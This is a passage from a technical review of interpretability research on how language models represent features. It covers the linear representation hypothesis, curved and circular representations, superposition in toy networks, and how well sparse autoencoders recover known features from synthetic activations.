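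| Assumed encoding | 64 dimensions | 128 dimensions | 1,024 dimensions |
|---|---|---|---|
| A subspace for each position | 0% | 1% | 100% |
| A subspace for each pair of neighbouring positions | 1% | 54% | 100% |
| A scale for each position | 87% | 89% | 94% |

The scaling edit also worked on the large networks, which do have a subspace for each position, so its success alone doesn't identify the encoding. The evidence about the small networks' encoding is that the scaling edit worked on them and both linear edits failed. Ordinary probes, including non-linear ones, also failed to read the whole sequence at once.

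The vector here is still a sum, but a probe can't read out its concepts separately. The vectors for "A in position 1" and "A in position 3" are parallel, so any probe that responds to one also responds to the other. Length also has a different meaning here, since a longer vector for A indicates an earlier A rather than a stronger A.

This result shows that ordinary training can produce a non-linear code when dimensions are scarce. It is weaker evidence about language models, almost all of which are transformers. A transformer keeps a separate activation for every token and can use the earlier ones, so it has less need to compress a sequence into one vector. The contents of an onion representation can also be read only in order. Csordás and colleagues suspect that large models may face similar pressure because they have far more features than dimensions, but they did not test a transformer.

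### Beliefs about a mean and a spread

In *The Shape of Beliefs*, Sarfati, Bigelow and colleagues (2026) give an example of curvature making steering go wrong in a transformer. They gave Llama 3.2 long lists of whole numbers drawn from a normal distribution. After about 100 numbers, the model's predictions for the next one closely matched the distribution, so it had in effect estimated the mean μ and standard deviation σ.

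The activations for different means formed one curve, and those for different spreads formed another. Linear probes distinguished nine means between 300 and 700 with 87 to 99 per cent accuracy, depending on the layer. However, a probe trained to separate 300 from 350 worked only on nearby pairs of values, so no single direction represented "higher mean" along the whole curve.

The researchers then tried to steer the model from a mean of 300 to 500 by moving its last-layer activation halfway along the straight line towards the activation for 700. The predictions centred on 500 but became much too spread out. Moving the activation along the curve kept the spread close to its intended value.

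The task itself doesn't force the encoding to be curved. The log probability of a number x under a normal distribution is

(μ/σ²)x − x²/(2σ²) + a constant.

Word scores at the last layer are dot products, so two fixed vectors would in principle be enough to encode the distribution, if we ignore a rescaling step just before the scores. One vector would change the score of each number x in proportion to x, and the other in proportion to x². Changing the mean would then move the activation along a straight line, so the curve is a finding about how Llama encodes the distribution.

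Sarfati and colleagues also tried to predict the activation for a new combination of mean and spread by adding the shift for the mean to the shift for the spread, but the predictions did not match the real activations. This may be because mean and spread are the wrong features, rather than because the sum formula fails. Even in the scheme with two fixed vectors, their separate shifts would not add up, because the coefficient μ/σ² depends on both. The shifts for a different choice of features might add up, as with the Othello stones. The study covers only lists of numbers in small models and does not identify which parts of the model create the curves.

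### Sums of convex regions

Fel, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Into the Rabbit Hull*, propose a general alternative, which they call the Minkowski representation hypothesis. In their account, a model has groups of reference points, or archetypes, such as one group for animals and another for colours. An activation takes a weighted average within each of a few groups and adds the results:

h = Σᵢ Σⱼ zᵢⱼaᵢⱼ, with every zᵢⱼ ≥ 0 and Σⱼ zᵢⱼ = 1 in each active group i.

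Here aᵢⱼ is archetype j of group i. The possible averages within one group fill a convex shape with the archetypes at its corners, such as a triangle for three archetypes. The hypothesis is named after the Minkowski sum, which is the set of points you get by adding every point of one shape to every point of another.

The formula is still a sum of vectors, but the weights in a group must add up to 1, so a concept cannot grow without limit. "Rabbit" is a point that an activation can approach, and pushing the activation past that point in the same direction takes it outside the region of valid activations. Fel and colleagues suggest that this could explain why strong steering often stops helping or backfires.

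Their theoretical argument is based on attention. Each head outputs a weighted average of vectors computed from the tokens, which is a point in a convex shape, and the layer adds these points together. But the corners of the shapes change with the input, whereas the hypothesis requires archetypes that stay the same across inputs.

The experiments used DINOv2, a model that processes images, and Fel and colleagues call the results preliminary:

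- Straight lines between two activations quickly left the region where real activations lie, while paths through neighbouring activations stayed close to it. The second result is nearly automatic, because such a path consists of short hops between real activations.
- Averages of just 10 archetypes per image reconstructed the activations with less error than a sparse autoencoder with 32,000 latents. However, the archetypes were specific to each image, and the autoencoder had to use one dictionary for all images.
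- Archetypes tended to be active together in distinct groups. This fits the hypothesis, but related features in a sparse sum could also be active together.

The results also may not carry over to language models. DINOv2's training objective compares images with 128,000 learned prototypes, which may itself encourage activations to cluster around reference points.

Even if the hypothesis is true, activations from one layer may not reveal the archetypes. For example, a regular hexagon is the Minkowski sum of two triangles but also of three line segments. Fel and colleagues therefore suggest using attention weights and earlier layers to recover the groups.

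### Is a circle still linear?

The standard defence of the linear hypothesis is that a circle lies in a plane, and a plane is a linear subspace. In a note in Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024), Chris Olah acknowledges that the definition in *Toy Models of Superposition* combined the claim that each feature is one-dimensional with the claim that features add and scale like vectors. He considers the second claim more important, and a circle violates only the first.

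The change is visible in the title of the work on weekdays. The first version, by Engels, Liao and colleagues (2024), was called *Not All Language Model Features Are Linear*. The later one added "One-Dimensionally" and agreed that the circles are linear in the subspace sense. Its revised hypothesis is

h = V₁f₁ + V₂f₂ + … + Vₘfₘ,

where each fᵢ is a short list of numbers (two for a circle) and the columns of the matrix Vᵢ span that feature's subspace. This still rules something out only if the subspaces are small and nearly orthogonal to one another. Otherwise any curve qualifies, because it lies in some subspace, if only the whole activation space.

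Features with more dimensions also leave room for fewer others. In the first version of their paper, Engels and colleagues proved that if features can have up to k dimensions, the exponent in the guaranteed number of nearly orthogonal features is divided by k², or by four for two-dimensional features. A real model would probably lose less, because many of its features could still be one-dimensional.

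The weekday circle can also be described as seven ordinary features, one direction per day. Suppose the days are evenly spaced vectors of length 1. The dot product with Tuesday's vector is 1 for Tuesday, 0.62 for Monday and Wednesday, and negative for the rest, so a threshold of 0.8 separates Tuesday from the other six days. Since a word usually names only one day, a dictionary of seven vectors with one active at a time reproduces every point.

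Treating the days as seven separate features misses how they relate to each other. Monday's vector plus Wednesday's equals 1.25 times Tuesday's, so activating both would look the same as activating Tuesday strongly. It also doesn't allow for values between the days. Olah suggested checking whether "midnight on Tuesday" falls between Tuesday and Wednesday. Engels and colleagues ran a similar test on Mistral with phrases such as "very late on Monday". Late times shifted the representation towards the next day and early times shifted it towards the previous one, which favours a continuous circle over seven separate features.

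Under the subspace reply, activations are still sums of components from different subspaces, and linear probes still work for fixed values such as "Tuesday". But "day of the week" has no single direction, so the rule of one direction per concept no longer holds, nor does the idea that a feature's value is its magnitude along that direction. The angle determines which day it is, though length can still show how strongly a day is present, as it seemed to in GPT-2.

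Adding a fixed offset also fails when the days of the week lie on a circle. The step from Monday to Tuesday points 51 degrees away from the step from Tuesday to Wednesday, and almost opposite to the step from Thursday to Friday. No fixed steering vector can move every day forward by one, although a fixed rotation can. *Mapping Semantic & Syntactic Relationships with Geometric Rotation* (Freenor and Alvarez, 2025) models negation and politeness as rotations of sentence vectors and presents their success as support for the linear representation hypothesis, with arcs in place of straight lines. If "linear" includes rotations, the days of the week are no longer a counterexample, but calling a concept linear no longer implies that adding a fixed vector will work.

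Nobody knows how common irreducible features are. Engels and colleagues could not say whether language models have few of them or whether their search, which looked at two dimensions at a time, missed most of them. Correlations in the training data alone can produce a circle in a small network, so finding a circle doesn't prove that a model computes with angles.

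## Small networks trained on artificial features

Nobody has a complete list of a language model's true features, so researchers can't check directly whether a circle or an overlap between vectors reflects how the model encodes them. In a small network trained on artificial data, researchers choose the features themselves and can see how the trained network represents each one. But they can't use such a network to test the assumptions they built into it.

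### Five features in two dimensions

Elhage and colleagues trained networks to compress a list x of m artificial features into d dimensions, with d smaller than m, and then restore it:

h = Wx

x̂ = ReLU(Wᵀh + b)

Each feature is 0 with probability S, its sparsity, and otherwise a random number between 0 and 1. The matrix W has one column Wᵢ per feature, which serves as both its representation vector and its probe vector. Training adjusts W and the bias b to minimise the average of

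Σᵢ Iᵢ(xᵢ − x̂ᵢ)²,

where the importance Iᵢ determines how much errors on feature i count.

With five features of varying importance and two dimensions, the solution depended on sparsity. The last column gives the share of inputs with only one active feature, leaving out inputs with none:

| Sparsity | What the network stores | One active feature |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | The two most important features, at right angles | 0% |
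| 80% | The four most important features, as two pairs of opposite vectors | 61% |
| 90% | All five features, as a pentagon | 80% |

Suppose only one feature in the pentagon is active, with the value 1, and all vectors have length 1. The dot products with the five columns are then 1, 0.31, −0.81, −0.81 and 0.31. The ReLU replaces the two negative values with 0, which is correct for absent features. A negative bias can remove the two values of 0.31, and slightly longer vectors offset the amount by which the bias lowers the active feature's output. The serious errors occur when several features are active at once, which happens less often as sparsity rises.

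For two on-off features and one dimension, we can calculate when sharing the dimension reduces error. Let each feature be active with probability p, independently of the other. If the network stores one feature and always outputs 0 for the other, its average squared error is p. If it stores them as opposite vectors, it makes errors only when both are active, when it outputs 0 for both, so its average squared error is 2p². Shi and colleagues note that sharing is therefore better when p is below one half. (If the network outputs the dropped feature's average value instead of 0, the threshold falls to one third.) Without the ReLU, each active feature would cause an error of 1 in the other's output, so the average squared error would be 2p, which is always worse than dropping one feature.

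When Elhage and colleagues varied sparsity and the second feature's importance in this two-feature network, the best solution changed abruptly between ignoring a feature, giving it the whole dimension and having both features share the dimension. Researchers at Redwood Research, DeepMind and OpenAI reproduced the main results. Tom McGrath of DeepMind found another solution for a version without a bias, in which the two vectors could point the same way when both features were important and often active. This makes the features indistinguishable.

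### Regular shapes

The pentagon is one of several regular arrangements. To find others, Elhage and colleagues gave a network 400 equally important features and 30 dimensions, and calculated what fraction of a dimension each feature received:

Dᵢ = ‖Wᵢ‖² / Σⱼ (Ŵᵢ·Wⱼ)²,

where Ŵᵢ is Wᵢ scaled to length 1. A feature at right angles to all others gets 1. In an equilateral triangle, each vector has a cosine of −0.5 with the other two, so each feature gets 1/(1 + 0.25 + 0.25) = 2/3. The measured values clustered at such fractions: 3/4 for tetrahedra, 2/3 for triangles, 1/2 for opposite pairs, 2/5 for pentagons and 3/8 for square antiprisms (cubes with one face twisted). Many of these shapes sat in subspaces at right angles to one another, so features in different shapes did not interfere.

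*Spectral Superposition* (2026) offers an explanation. In trained networks, the fractions nearly add up to the number of dimensions. The paper proves that if they add up to it exactly, each feature lies in one of several mutually orthogonal subspaces, and the features within each subspace form a tight frame, which means that they cover all its directions equally. Triangles, tetrahedra and pentagons are all tight frames.

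Elhage and colleagues wrote that some of this structure seems "too elegant to be true" and suspected it was partly specific to their toy network. They expected superposition to carry over to real models but were much less sure that the geometry would.

### Changing the loss or the task

Their caution was justified, because similar networks with a different objective produce different arrangements. Shi and colleagues describe a variant by Scherlis and colleagues with a quadratic objective, which favours one large group of overlapping features where the ReLU network forms small shapes. In this variant, whether features share dimensions depends on their kurtosis. For features that average zero, this is the average fourth power divided by the square of the average square. Sharing can help only when the kurtosis is above 3, the value for a normal distribution. A feature that is +1 or −1 with total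 probability p, and otherwise 0, has a kurtosis of 1/p, so sharing can help only if the feature is active less than a third of the time.

Whether the network even needs a ReLU depends on the loss. Suppose only one feature is ever active at a time and the loss ignores the outputs for inactive features. A purely linear network could then place any number of unit vectors around a circle, one per feature, and achieve zero loss.

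Features can also share neurons when a network has enough neurons to give each feature its own. Shi and colleagues report that random starting weights can assign several features to one neuron in such networks, and that a training penalty that encourages sparse activity can keep them there. A neuron that responds to several features therefore does not prove that the network had too few dimensions.

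The choice of loss matters even more when a network has to compute something. In one toy task, a network with 50 neurons must output the ReLU of each of 100 sparse inputs. In an early version of the task, the trained network did better than one that handled 50 inputs perfectly and ignored the other 50, which suggested that it was computing more functions than it had neurons. Bhagat, Molas-Medina and colleagues (2026), in *Compressed Computation is (probably) not Computation in Superposition*, found that the target outputs had accidentally mixed the inputs together, and that the advantage vanished when they removed this mixing.

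Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim (2026), in *Compressed Computation under L⁴ Loss is likely Computation in Superposition*, trained the corrected network with different losses. Under squared error, it learned only half of the 100 functions. Under the fourth power of the error, it learned all 100 about equally well. Each feature activated 5 to 7 of the 50 neurons, and each neuron responded to 10 to 12 features. The other exponents they tried, from 2.5 to 8, also spread the errors evenly. A higher exponent favours sharing neurons because it penalises large errors more. One error of 1 and four errors of 0.5 have the same total when squared, but when raised to the fourth power, the four smaller errors total only a quarter as much.

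### Linearity is part of the design

The storage experiment by Elhage and colleagues cannot test the linear representation hypothesis. By the rules of matrix multiplication,

h = Wx = x₁W₁ + x₂W₂ + … + xₘWₘ.

This is the sum formula for linear representation in the strict sense, with the columns of W as the representation vectors. It holds exactly for any matrix W, even a random one before training, so no result could have contradicted it.

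The researchers gave the network each feature as a separate, already computed number and allowed only a linear map into the hidden layer. A language model instead receives a sequence of tokens, and its earlier layers have to compute a feature such as "is sarcastic", which is a complicated non-linear function of those tokens. The toy network also had to recover each feature with one dot product, a bias and a ReLU, so it couldn't have used a scheme like the one that packs two numbers into the digits of a third.

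The experiment tests whether superposition helps the network, assuming that it represents features linearly. The answer could have been no, with the network keeping only as many features as it had dimensions, as it did when the features were always active. Elhage and colleagues describe linearity as an assumption of the paper and argue for it on other grounds.

### Networks that have to find the concepts

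To test whether linear directions emerge from training, researchers need inputs that don't already list the concepts. Yang, Saxe and Latham (2026), in *How are linear representations learned?*, used two concepts, shape and colour, coded as s and c with values of +1 or −1. The average input for each combination can be any function of the two, and every such function has the form

constant + s·p + c·q + sc·r

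for some vectors p, q and r. The last term depends on the combination, and it prevents shape from having one direction. The offset from circle to square is 2(p + r) for red objects and 2(p − r) for blue ones. If p and r are orthogonal, the cosine similarity of these offsets is

(1 − ν) / (1 + ν), where ν = ‖r‖²/‖p‖².

The target outputs have a ν of their own. For a two-layer linear network with symmetrical data and an output layer that is always optimal, Yang and colleagues prove that the cosine in the hidden layer eventually reaches

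(1 − √(ν_in ν_out)) / (1 + √(ν_in ν_out)).

Suppose ν_in = 1, so the two shape offsets in the input are at right angles. If the targets are separate labels for shape and colour, ν_out is 0 and the hidden offsets become parallel. If ν_out is 0.25, their cosine reaches only 0.33. Training produces the linearity here, and it can be partial. In ReLU networks, linearity depends less on the targets and more on the inputs. The cosine in a deep image network levelled off well below 1.

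Separate labels still specify which concepts the network should use, so part of the assumption is now in the targets instead of the inputs. *Complete or Sparse* (2026) proves that a sufficiently flexible classifier whose inputs are non-linear mixtures of hidden variables recovers the variables that matter for its labels, up to a linear mixing. But this theorem also puts part of the assumption in the targets, because it requires the scores behind the label probabilities to be linear in those variables. These results explain why training on suitable targets can produce linear directions, but not whether predicting the next word provides such targets for most concepts.

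### Correlated features

Elhage and colleagues mostly used independent features, whereas words in real text occur together in patterns. *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry* trained the same kind of network on Wikipedia text. The features were the 10,000 most frequent words, excluding words such as "the". Each feature was 1 if its word appeared in a passage and 0 otherwise.

In the study, superposition is linear if the feature vectors overlap but a linear decoder can still recover the features accurately, and non-linear if only a non-linear decoder can. The pair of features represented by opposite directions in one dimension is in non-linear superposition, because recovering them requires the ReLU.

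Linear superposition relies on correlations between features. Suppose "December" and "Christmas" always appear together, and the network stores both in one dimension with the same vector, of length 0.71. When both are present, the activation is 1.41. The network reads each word by multiplying the activation by 0.71, which gives the correct value of 1. Half of that value comes from the other word, so the interference helps. If "December" appeared alone, both readings would be 0.5 instead of 1 for "December" and 0 for "Christmas".

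Linear superposition also needs smaller weights. To filter out interference with a ReLU, the network needs a vector of length about 1 for each of the m features, so the squared lengths add up to about m. If the features vary in only d independent ways, a linear solution can recover them all with squared lengths that add up to d. For 10,000 words in 1,000 dimensions, the linear total is about a tenth of the ReLU total. Weight decay, a common training penalty on squared weights, therefore favours linear superposition, as does a tight bottleneck, where d is much smaller than m.

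In a test with 12 artificial "months" whose neighbours tended to occur together, the ReLU network arranged the months' vectors in a circle when it had fewer than six dimensions. With 6 to 10 dimensions, it arranged them in opposite pairs, and with 12, it gave each month its own dimension.

The networks trained on Wikipedia behaved similarly. With 200 dimensions, the vectors formed clusters of related words, such as names or sports. The clusters weakened at 800 dimensions but returned with weight decay. The vectors for the real months formed a circle. Principal component analysis of the word data, without any network, gave the same circle, because January appears more often with February than with August. A linear decoder recovered the months with an explained variance of 0.98, so they were in linear superposition even though their vectors formed a circle.

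However, in a network with 800 dimensions and a threshold of 0.5, only the 522 most frequent words were in linear superposition, meaning they could be recovered without the ReLU. Another 4,073 were in non-linear superposition and could be recovered only with it. Some words relied on both mechanisms. The network's output for "Beatles" was weak when the word appeared alone. Related words increased that output when they appeared alongside "Beatles", and the ReLU and a negative bias suppressed false positives when they appeared without it.

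Words clustered by topic even when the network recovered them poorly, with an explained variance below 0.3. A cluster in a real model may therefore reflect only which words tend to occur together.

### Presence and value

Correlations can't explain every circle. In the same study, a network trained to add whole numbers modulo 113, where the count returns to 0 after 112, arranged the numbers in circles. Each pair of numbers appeared only once, so no two numbers occurred together more often than others. Another network learned whether one US city lies north, south, east or west of another. Linear probes recovered the coordinates of cities left out of the fitting, with an explained variance of 0.98.

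The study explains the difference by distinguishing two kinds of feature. A presence-coding feature is a yes-or-no property that a linear classifier can detect, such as whether the word "January" appears. A value-coding feature is a number that a linear probe can read, such as a longitude or the cosine of an angle. If a network stores the cosine and sine of an angle in two directions, plotting them gives a circle even if the directions are orthogonal and nothing is in superposition.

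The networks relied on these values. When the researchers kept only the directions for the coordinates, accuracy on the city task fell from 98 to 93 per cent. When they removed only those directions, it fell to 22 per cent. For addition, accuracy fell from 100 per cent to 94 per cent in the first test and to 3 per cent in the second.

This affects how we should interpret circles in language models. If the months are presence-coding features, each has its own vector, and the activation for a text that mentions several months is the sum of their vectors. The circle then describes how those vectors overlap, so it doesn't contradict linear representation. If a model instead stores a cosine and a sine, a linear probe can still read both. But doubling an ordinary feature makes it stronger, while doubling the cosine gives a different angle or an impossible one. That conflicts with the idea that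 a feature's strength is its length along a direction.

A plot of a circle can't show whether the circle comes from word statistics or value coding. It helps to check whether the order of words on the circle matches how often they occur together in the training data, and whether moving a point along the circle changes the model's answers as the angle predicts. GPT-2 had a weekday circle but could not use it for arithmetic, which fits a circle inherited from word statistics. Mistral's answers followed the angle, which fits value coding better. Both explanations can be true, since a model could inherit a circle from its training data and then learn to calculate with it.

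The Wikipedia networks show that linear features can form circles. They cannot show how often each case occurs in language models, because their hidden layer is also a linear map of features that the researchers supplied. The researchers also found clusters and a circle of months in a two-layer transformer that received ordinary text and whose design does not guarantee the sum formula. But they had trained it to list the words it had seen so far, so the training targets still determined which features it had to encode.

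## Artificial activations built by adding feature vectors

When researchers train a small network on features they supply, training still determines the feature vectors. In another kind of experiment, researchers use no such network and choose the feature vectors themselves. They add the vectors up according to the sum formula and test whether a sparse autoencoder (SAE) can recover them from the sums alone. These experiments can show whether an SAE would find the feature vectors if a language model's activations were sums of them, but not whether the activations are such sums. So far, SAEs have mostly failed to recover the vectors.

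### The recipe

The basic procedure has five steps:

1. Draw a random vector dᵢ of length 1 for each feature i.
2. Optionally, push the vectors apart by adjusting them to reduce the sum of their squared dot products, then restore their lengths to 1.
3. Choose which features are active, for instance by giving each feature i a fixed probability pᵢ.
4. Draw a positive coefficient cᵢ for each active feature and set all other coefficients to 0.
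5. Add up the results, along with a constant vector b (the bias):

h = c₁d₁ + c₂d₂ + … + cₘdₘ + b.

Steps 1 and 2 happen once, and steps 3 to 5 repeat for each new activation. The vectors and coefficients are the ground truth and are never given to the SAE.

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso built SynthSAEBench to make this recipe more realistic. The benchmark, used earlier as an example of interference, has 16,384 features in 768 dimensions, with an average of 34 features active at a time. The base probability of a feature being active ranges from 40 per cent for the most common feature to 0.05 per cent for the rarest.

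The features also form 128 trees, each with one root, 4 children, 16 grandchildren and 64 great-grandchildren, for a total of 10,880 features. A child can be active only if its parent is, and at most one child of each parent can be active at a time. For example, "dog" and "bird" could be children of "animal". A child's coefficient grows with its parent's.

Finally, some features tend to occur together. The benchmark draws a normally distributed number for every feature and activates the feature if its number exceeds a threshold (1.64 for a feature with a probability of 5 per cent). If the numbers for "December" and "Christmas" are positively correlated, the two features will tend to be active together. These correlations are weak in the standard settings, typically about 0.05, and can be positive or negative.

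Chanin and Garriga-Alonso matched the average length of their artificial activations to that of the activations in one layer of Pythia-160M, a small language model. They guessed most of the other settings, such as the number of features and the depth of the hierarchy, because nobody knows the true values for a language model.

### Scoring the recovered features

Explained variance measures how well an SAE reconstructs the activations, and researchers can calculate it for real models too. Two other scores need the ground truth:

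- The mean correlation coefficient (MCC) pairs each latent's decoder vector with a different true feature vector, in the way that gives the highest total cosine similarity (ignoring signs), and averages the cosines. A perfect dictionary scores 1. Random vectors in SynthSAEBench would score about 0.15 at most.
- The F1 score treats each latent as a detector for the true feature whose vector is closest to its own. Precision P is the share of the latent's activations where the feature is present, and recall R is the share of the feature's occurrences that the latent detects. F1 is 2PR/(P + R).

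A latent that is active on 80 out of 100 texts about animals, and on no other texts, has a precision of 1, a recall of 0.8 and an F1 of 0.89.

### Results on SynthSAEBench

SAEs differ mainly in how they limit the number of active latents. The standard kind uses the penalty on the sum of the latents. The others work as follows:

- TopK keeps the k largest latents for each activation and sets the rest to zero.
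- BatchTopK keeps the largest latents across a whole batch of activations, so k is only the average per activation.
- JumpReLU sets a latent to zero unless it exceeds a threshold learned for that latent.
- Matryoshka SAEs nest smaller dictionaries inside larger ones. In the benchmark, the first 128, 512 and 2,048 latents each have to reconstruct the activation without help from the rest.
- Matching pursuit picks latents one at a time. It takes the vector with the largest dot product with the activation, subtracts that vector's contribution and repeats the process on what is left.

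Chanin and Garriga-Alonso trained all of these except plain TopK, giving each SAE 4,096 latents. They deliberately used fewer latents than there are true features, because they assume that SAEs trained on language models also have fewer latents than features.

Matryoshka SAEs recovered the features best, with the highest MCC and a peak F1 of about 0.88, but they reconstructed the activations poorly. Matching pursuit had the highest explained variance but low MCC and F1. Someone who chose a method by reconstruction alone, as might be necessary on a real model, would have picked one of the worst at recovering features.

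Linear probes trained with the correct labels reached an average F1 of 0.974 on the 4,096 most common features. This is compatible with the earlier estimate of about 140 false alarms per text, which treated all 16,384 features as equally rare and used the same threshold for each. False alarms matter less for the more common features that the probes covered, and each probe had its own threshold.

The comparison with SAEs isn't exact, because the SAE score averages over whichever features the latents match. But the probes' success shows that most of the information was linearly accessible, so SAEs didn't fail for lack of it.

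To find out why matching pursuit reconstructs so well, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso varied the number of dimensions from 256 to 1,536 while keeping the number of features fixed. Feature vectors overlap more when there are fewer dimensions. The greater overlap lowered explained variance for every other method but raised it for matching pursuit, even though matching pursuit's MCC and F1 fell.

A dictionary of random vectors shows how this can happen. The closest of 4,096 random vectors to a given activation has a cosine of about 0.22 with it in 256 dimensions, but only 0.09 in 1,536. Subtracting that vector's contribution removes a share of the activation's squared length equal to the square of the cosine, which is about 5 per cent in 256 dimensions and less than 1 per cent in 1,536. Matching pursuit chooses each latent according to what remains, so it can exploit many such accidental overlaps.

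### A simpler simulation with worse results

Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, left out the hierarchy and the correlations. They used 3,200 random feature vectors in 100 dimensions, and on average 20 were active at a time. They gave each SAE 3,200 latents and a target of 20 active latents to match the data. They counted a feature as recovered if some latent's vector had a cosine similarity above 0.8 with it.

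In one version, every feature was active with the same probability, 0.6 per cent. In the other, the probabilities ranged from 6 per cent down to about 1 in 300,000.

| SAE | Features recovered, equal rates | Features recovered, skewed rates |
|---|---|---|
| TopK | 99.9% | 43% |
| BatchTopK | 0.1% (3 of 3,200) | 7–9% |
| JumpReLU and Matryoshka | almost none | 7–9% |

The three methods that failed with equal rates still had an explained variance of about 0.67. With skewed rates, all four reached about 0.71.

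A random dictionary could almost match these values in so few dimensions. Among 3,200 random directions in 100 dimensions, the 20 closest to a given activation have an average cosine of about 0.28 with it. The best weighted sum of those 20 vectors reproduces roughly two thirds of the activation's squared length. An explained variance of 0.67 is therefore no evidence that an SAE has found the right vectors.

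With skewed rates, the SAEs found almost only the most common features. The most common 43 per cent of features account for almost 99 per cent of all activity, so TopK missed less of it than one would think from its score. The other three methods missed a large part of the activity, because the most common 7 to 9 per cent of features account for only 50 to 60 per cent of it. Even TopK would not have helped someone looking for a rare but dangerous feature.

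Korznikov and colleagues describe the version with equal rates as the simplest toy setting, but its typical interference is √(20/100) ≈ 0.45, about twice as large as in the SynthSAEBench example. In the simulations in *Stop Probing, Start Coding* (Barin-Pacela, Joshi and colleagues, 2026), recovery improved sharply above about 2k ln(m/k) dimensions, where k is the number of active features and m the total. By this rule, Korznikov and colleagues' simulation would need about 200 dimensions but has 100, while SynthSAEBench would need about 420 and has 768. TopK's success shows that the vectors could still be learned, at least when all features were equally common.

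### Why the rankings differ

Matryoshka SAEs came first in one study and were among the failures in the other. In a third simulation, by Tang, Saini and colleagues (2025), in *A Unified Theory of Sparse Dictionary Learning in Mechanistic Interpretability*, three methods did about equally well:

| | SynthSAEBench | Korznikov and colleagues | Tang and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| True features | 16,384 | 3,200 | 1,000 |
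| Dimensions | 768 | 100 | 768 |
| Active features | 34 | 20 | about 10 |
| Latents | 4,096 | 3,200 | 16,000 |
| Best recovery | Matryoshka | TopK | TopK, BatchTopK and Matryoshka (84–85%) |

Part of the explanation is that SynthSAEBench did not include plain TopK. The structure of the data also matters. The nested dictionaries of a Matryoshka SAE suit hierarchical data because the first few latents can represent general features and the rest can represent specific ones. The match is particularly close in SynthSAEBench, whose trees have 128 roots, 512 children and 2,048 grandchildren, the same numbers as the sizes of the inner dictionaries. But Matryoshka SAEs also did best with a deeper hierarchy that had different numbers. Korznikov and colleagues used independent features, so their data had no hierarchy for the nested dictionaries to capture.

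But the data can't be the whole explanation, because Korznikov and colleagues also ran their four methods on SynthSAEBench and ranked them differently than its creators did. They averaged the cosine between each true feature and its closest latent. With 20 active latents, TopK scored 0.64, JumpReLU 0.44, BatchTopK 0.32 and Matryoshka 0.31.

The two teams used different scores and may have used different dictionary sizes. Korznikov and colleagues kept the settings of their own simulation, which had one latent per true feature, whereas SynthSAEBench recommends one latent for every four true features. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso also tuned JumpReLU for synthetic data and changed the training of Matryoshka SAEs so that fewer latents stayed inactive. Neither team has isolated which of these differences reversed the ranking. Until someone does, anyone who claims that one kind of SAE recovers features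 better than another should specify the data, the dictionary size and the training procedure.

### Why an SAE can prefer the wrong vectors

An SAE can learn the wrong vectors even when training works perfectly, because they can score better on its objective than the right ones. Suppose "animal" has the vector (1, 0) and "dog" has (0, 1). A text about a cat produces the activation (1, 0). A text about a dog produces (1, 1), because every dog is an animal. In this example, 20 per cent of texts are about animals other than dogs and 5 per cent are about dogs.

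The correct dictionary contains (1, 0) and (0, 1). On a dog text, both latents have the value 1. An alternative dictionary contains (1, 0) and (0.71, 0.71), a blend of the two features scaled to length 1. On a dog text, only the second latent is active, with the value 1.41. Both dictionaries reconstruct every text perfectly, but they differ in the average penalty:

correct: 0.20 × 1 + 0.05 × 2 = 0.30

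alternative: 0.20 × 1 + 0.05 × 1.41 = 0.27

SAE training therefore favours the alternative. This is also true if the penalty counts active latents instead of adding up their values, since the alternative has an average of 0.25 active latents per text, against 0.30. The encoder can implement it easily, because the vector (1, −1) gives 1 for a cat text and 0 for a dog text. The first latent now detects "animal, but not dog", so it is active on only 80 per cent of the texts about animals, which lowers its F1 for "animal" to 0.89.

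Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues call this feature absorption in *A is for Absorption* (2024). They trained an SAE with four latents on four features with orthogonal vectors in 50 dimensions. When the features were independent, the SAE recovered all four perfectly. When one feature could occur only together with another, the SAE learned a blend of the two.

Absorption depends on the hierarchy. If "dog" could occur without "animal", reconstructing the activation (0, 1) would require subtracting (1, 0) from 1.41 times the blend, which the autoencoder can't do because latents can't be negative.

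The same researchers found absorption in every language-model SAE they tested. In one SAE for Gemma-2-2B, a latent that appeared to detect words starting with S was inactive on "short". A latent for "short" was active instead and contributed the "starts with S" direction. Removing that direction from the "short" latent's vector eliminated most of the latent's effect on the model's ability to name the first letter.

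A different problem arises when the dictionary is too small. If an SAE has only one latent for "animal" and "dog", a mixture of the two can give a lower error than "animal", the more common feature, alone. In the example above, representing only "animal" gives an average squared error of 0.05, all of it from dog texts. The vector (0.97, 0.23) reduces the error to 0.038, because it captures part of the dog feature and adds only a small error on texts about other animals.

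Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso (2025), in *Feature Hedging*, ran this experiment with the same probabilities and also found a dog component about a quarter as large as the animal component. They call this feature hedging. The reconstruction error causes it, so a stronger sparsity penalty doesn't fix it here. Any correlation between the two features can lead to hedging, even without a hierarchy. If the features tend not to occur together, the latent includes a negative amount of the missing feature.

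Absorption gets worse in larger dictionaries and hedging gets worse in smaller ones, so changing the dictionary size can't solve both problems. Matryoshka SAEs reduce absorption because their inner dictionaries have to represent general features without using the specific ones. But each inner dictionary is very small, which increases hedging.

### When training gets stuck

Neither problem explains the results of the simulation by Korznikov and colleagues, where the features were independent and there was one latent per feature. They suggest that TopK did better because its hard limit on active latents allows fewer alternative solutions.

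Tang and colleagues prove that if features appear one at a time and an SAE has more latents than there are features, many different dictionaries reconstruct the activations perfectly, and some contain none of the true vectors.

Training can also stop at a plainly bad dictionary. In one example from Tang and colleagues, the features are (1, 0) and (0, 1), only one is active at a time, and the SAE may use one latent per activation. If the first latent responds equally to both features and has the decoder vector (0.5, 0.5), and the second latent is never active, the SAE outputs (0.5, 0.5) every time, although a perfect solution exists. Small changes to the encoder alone or the decoder alone can't reduce the error, and the inactive latent receives no signal to improve it. They prove that a similar trap exists for every way the encoder can group features.

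Barin-Pacela and colleagues found that the main problem was the dictionary rather than the encoder. They compared SAEs with sparse coding, which fits each activation separately instead of using an encoder, on data with between 50 and 10,000 features. They tested whether each method could predict a property that depended on one feature when the features appeared in combinations absent from training. With the true dictionary, sparse coding was about 97 per cent accurate, whatever the number of features. With a dictionary learned by an SAE, sparse coding recovered features hardly any better than the SAE's own encoder.

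An older dictionary-learning method did well with up to about 500 features but also failed on larger problems. With 5,000 features, its vectors had an average cosine similarity of only about 0.25 with the true ones. This suggests that the task itself is part of the difficulty, not just the design of SAEs. Korznikov and colleagues likewise cite proofs that learning a sparse dictionary can be computationally intractable in general.

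### Using synthetic activations to test causes and scores

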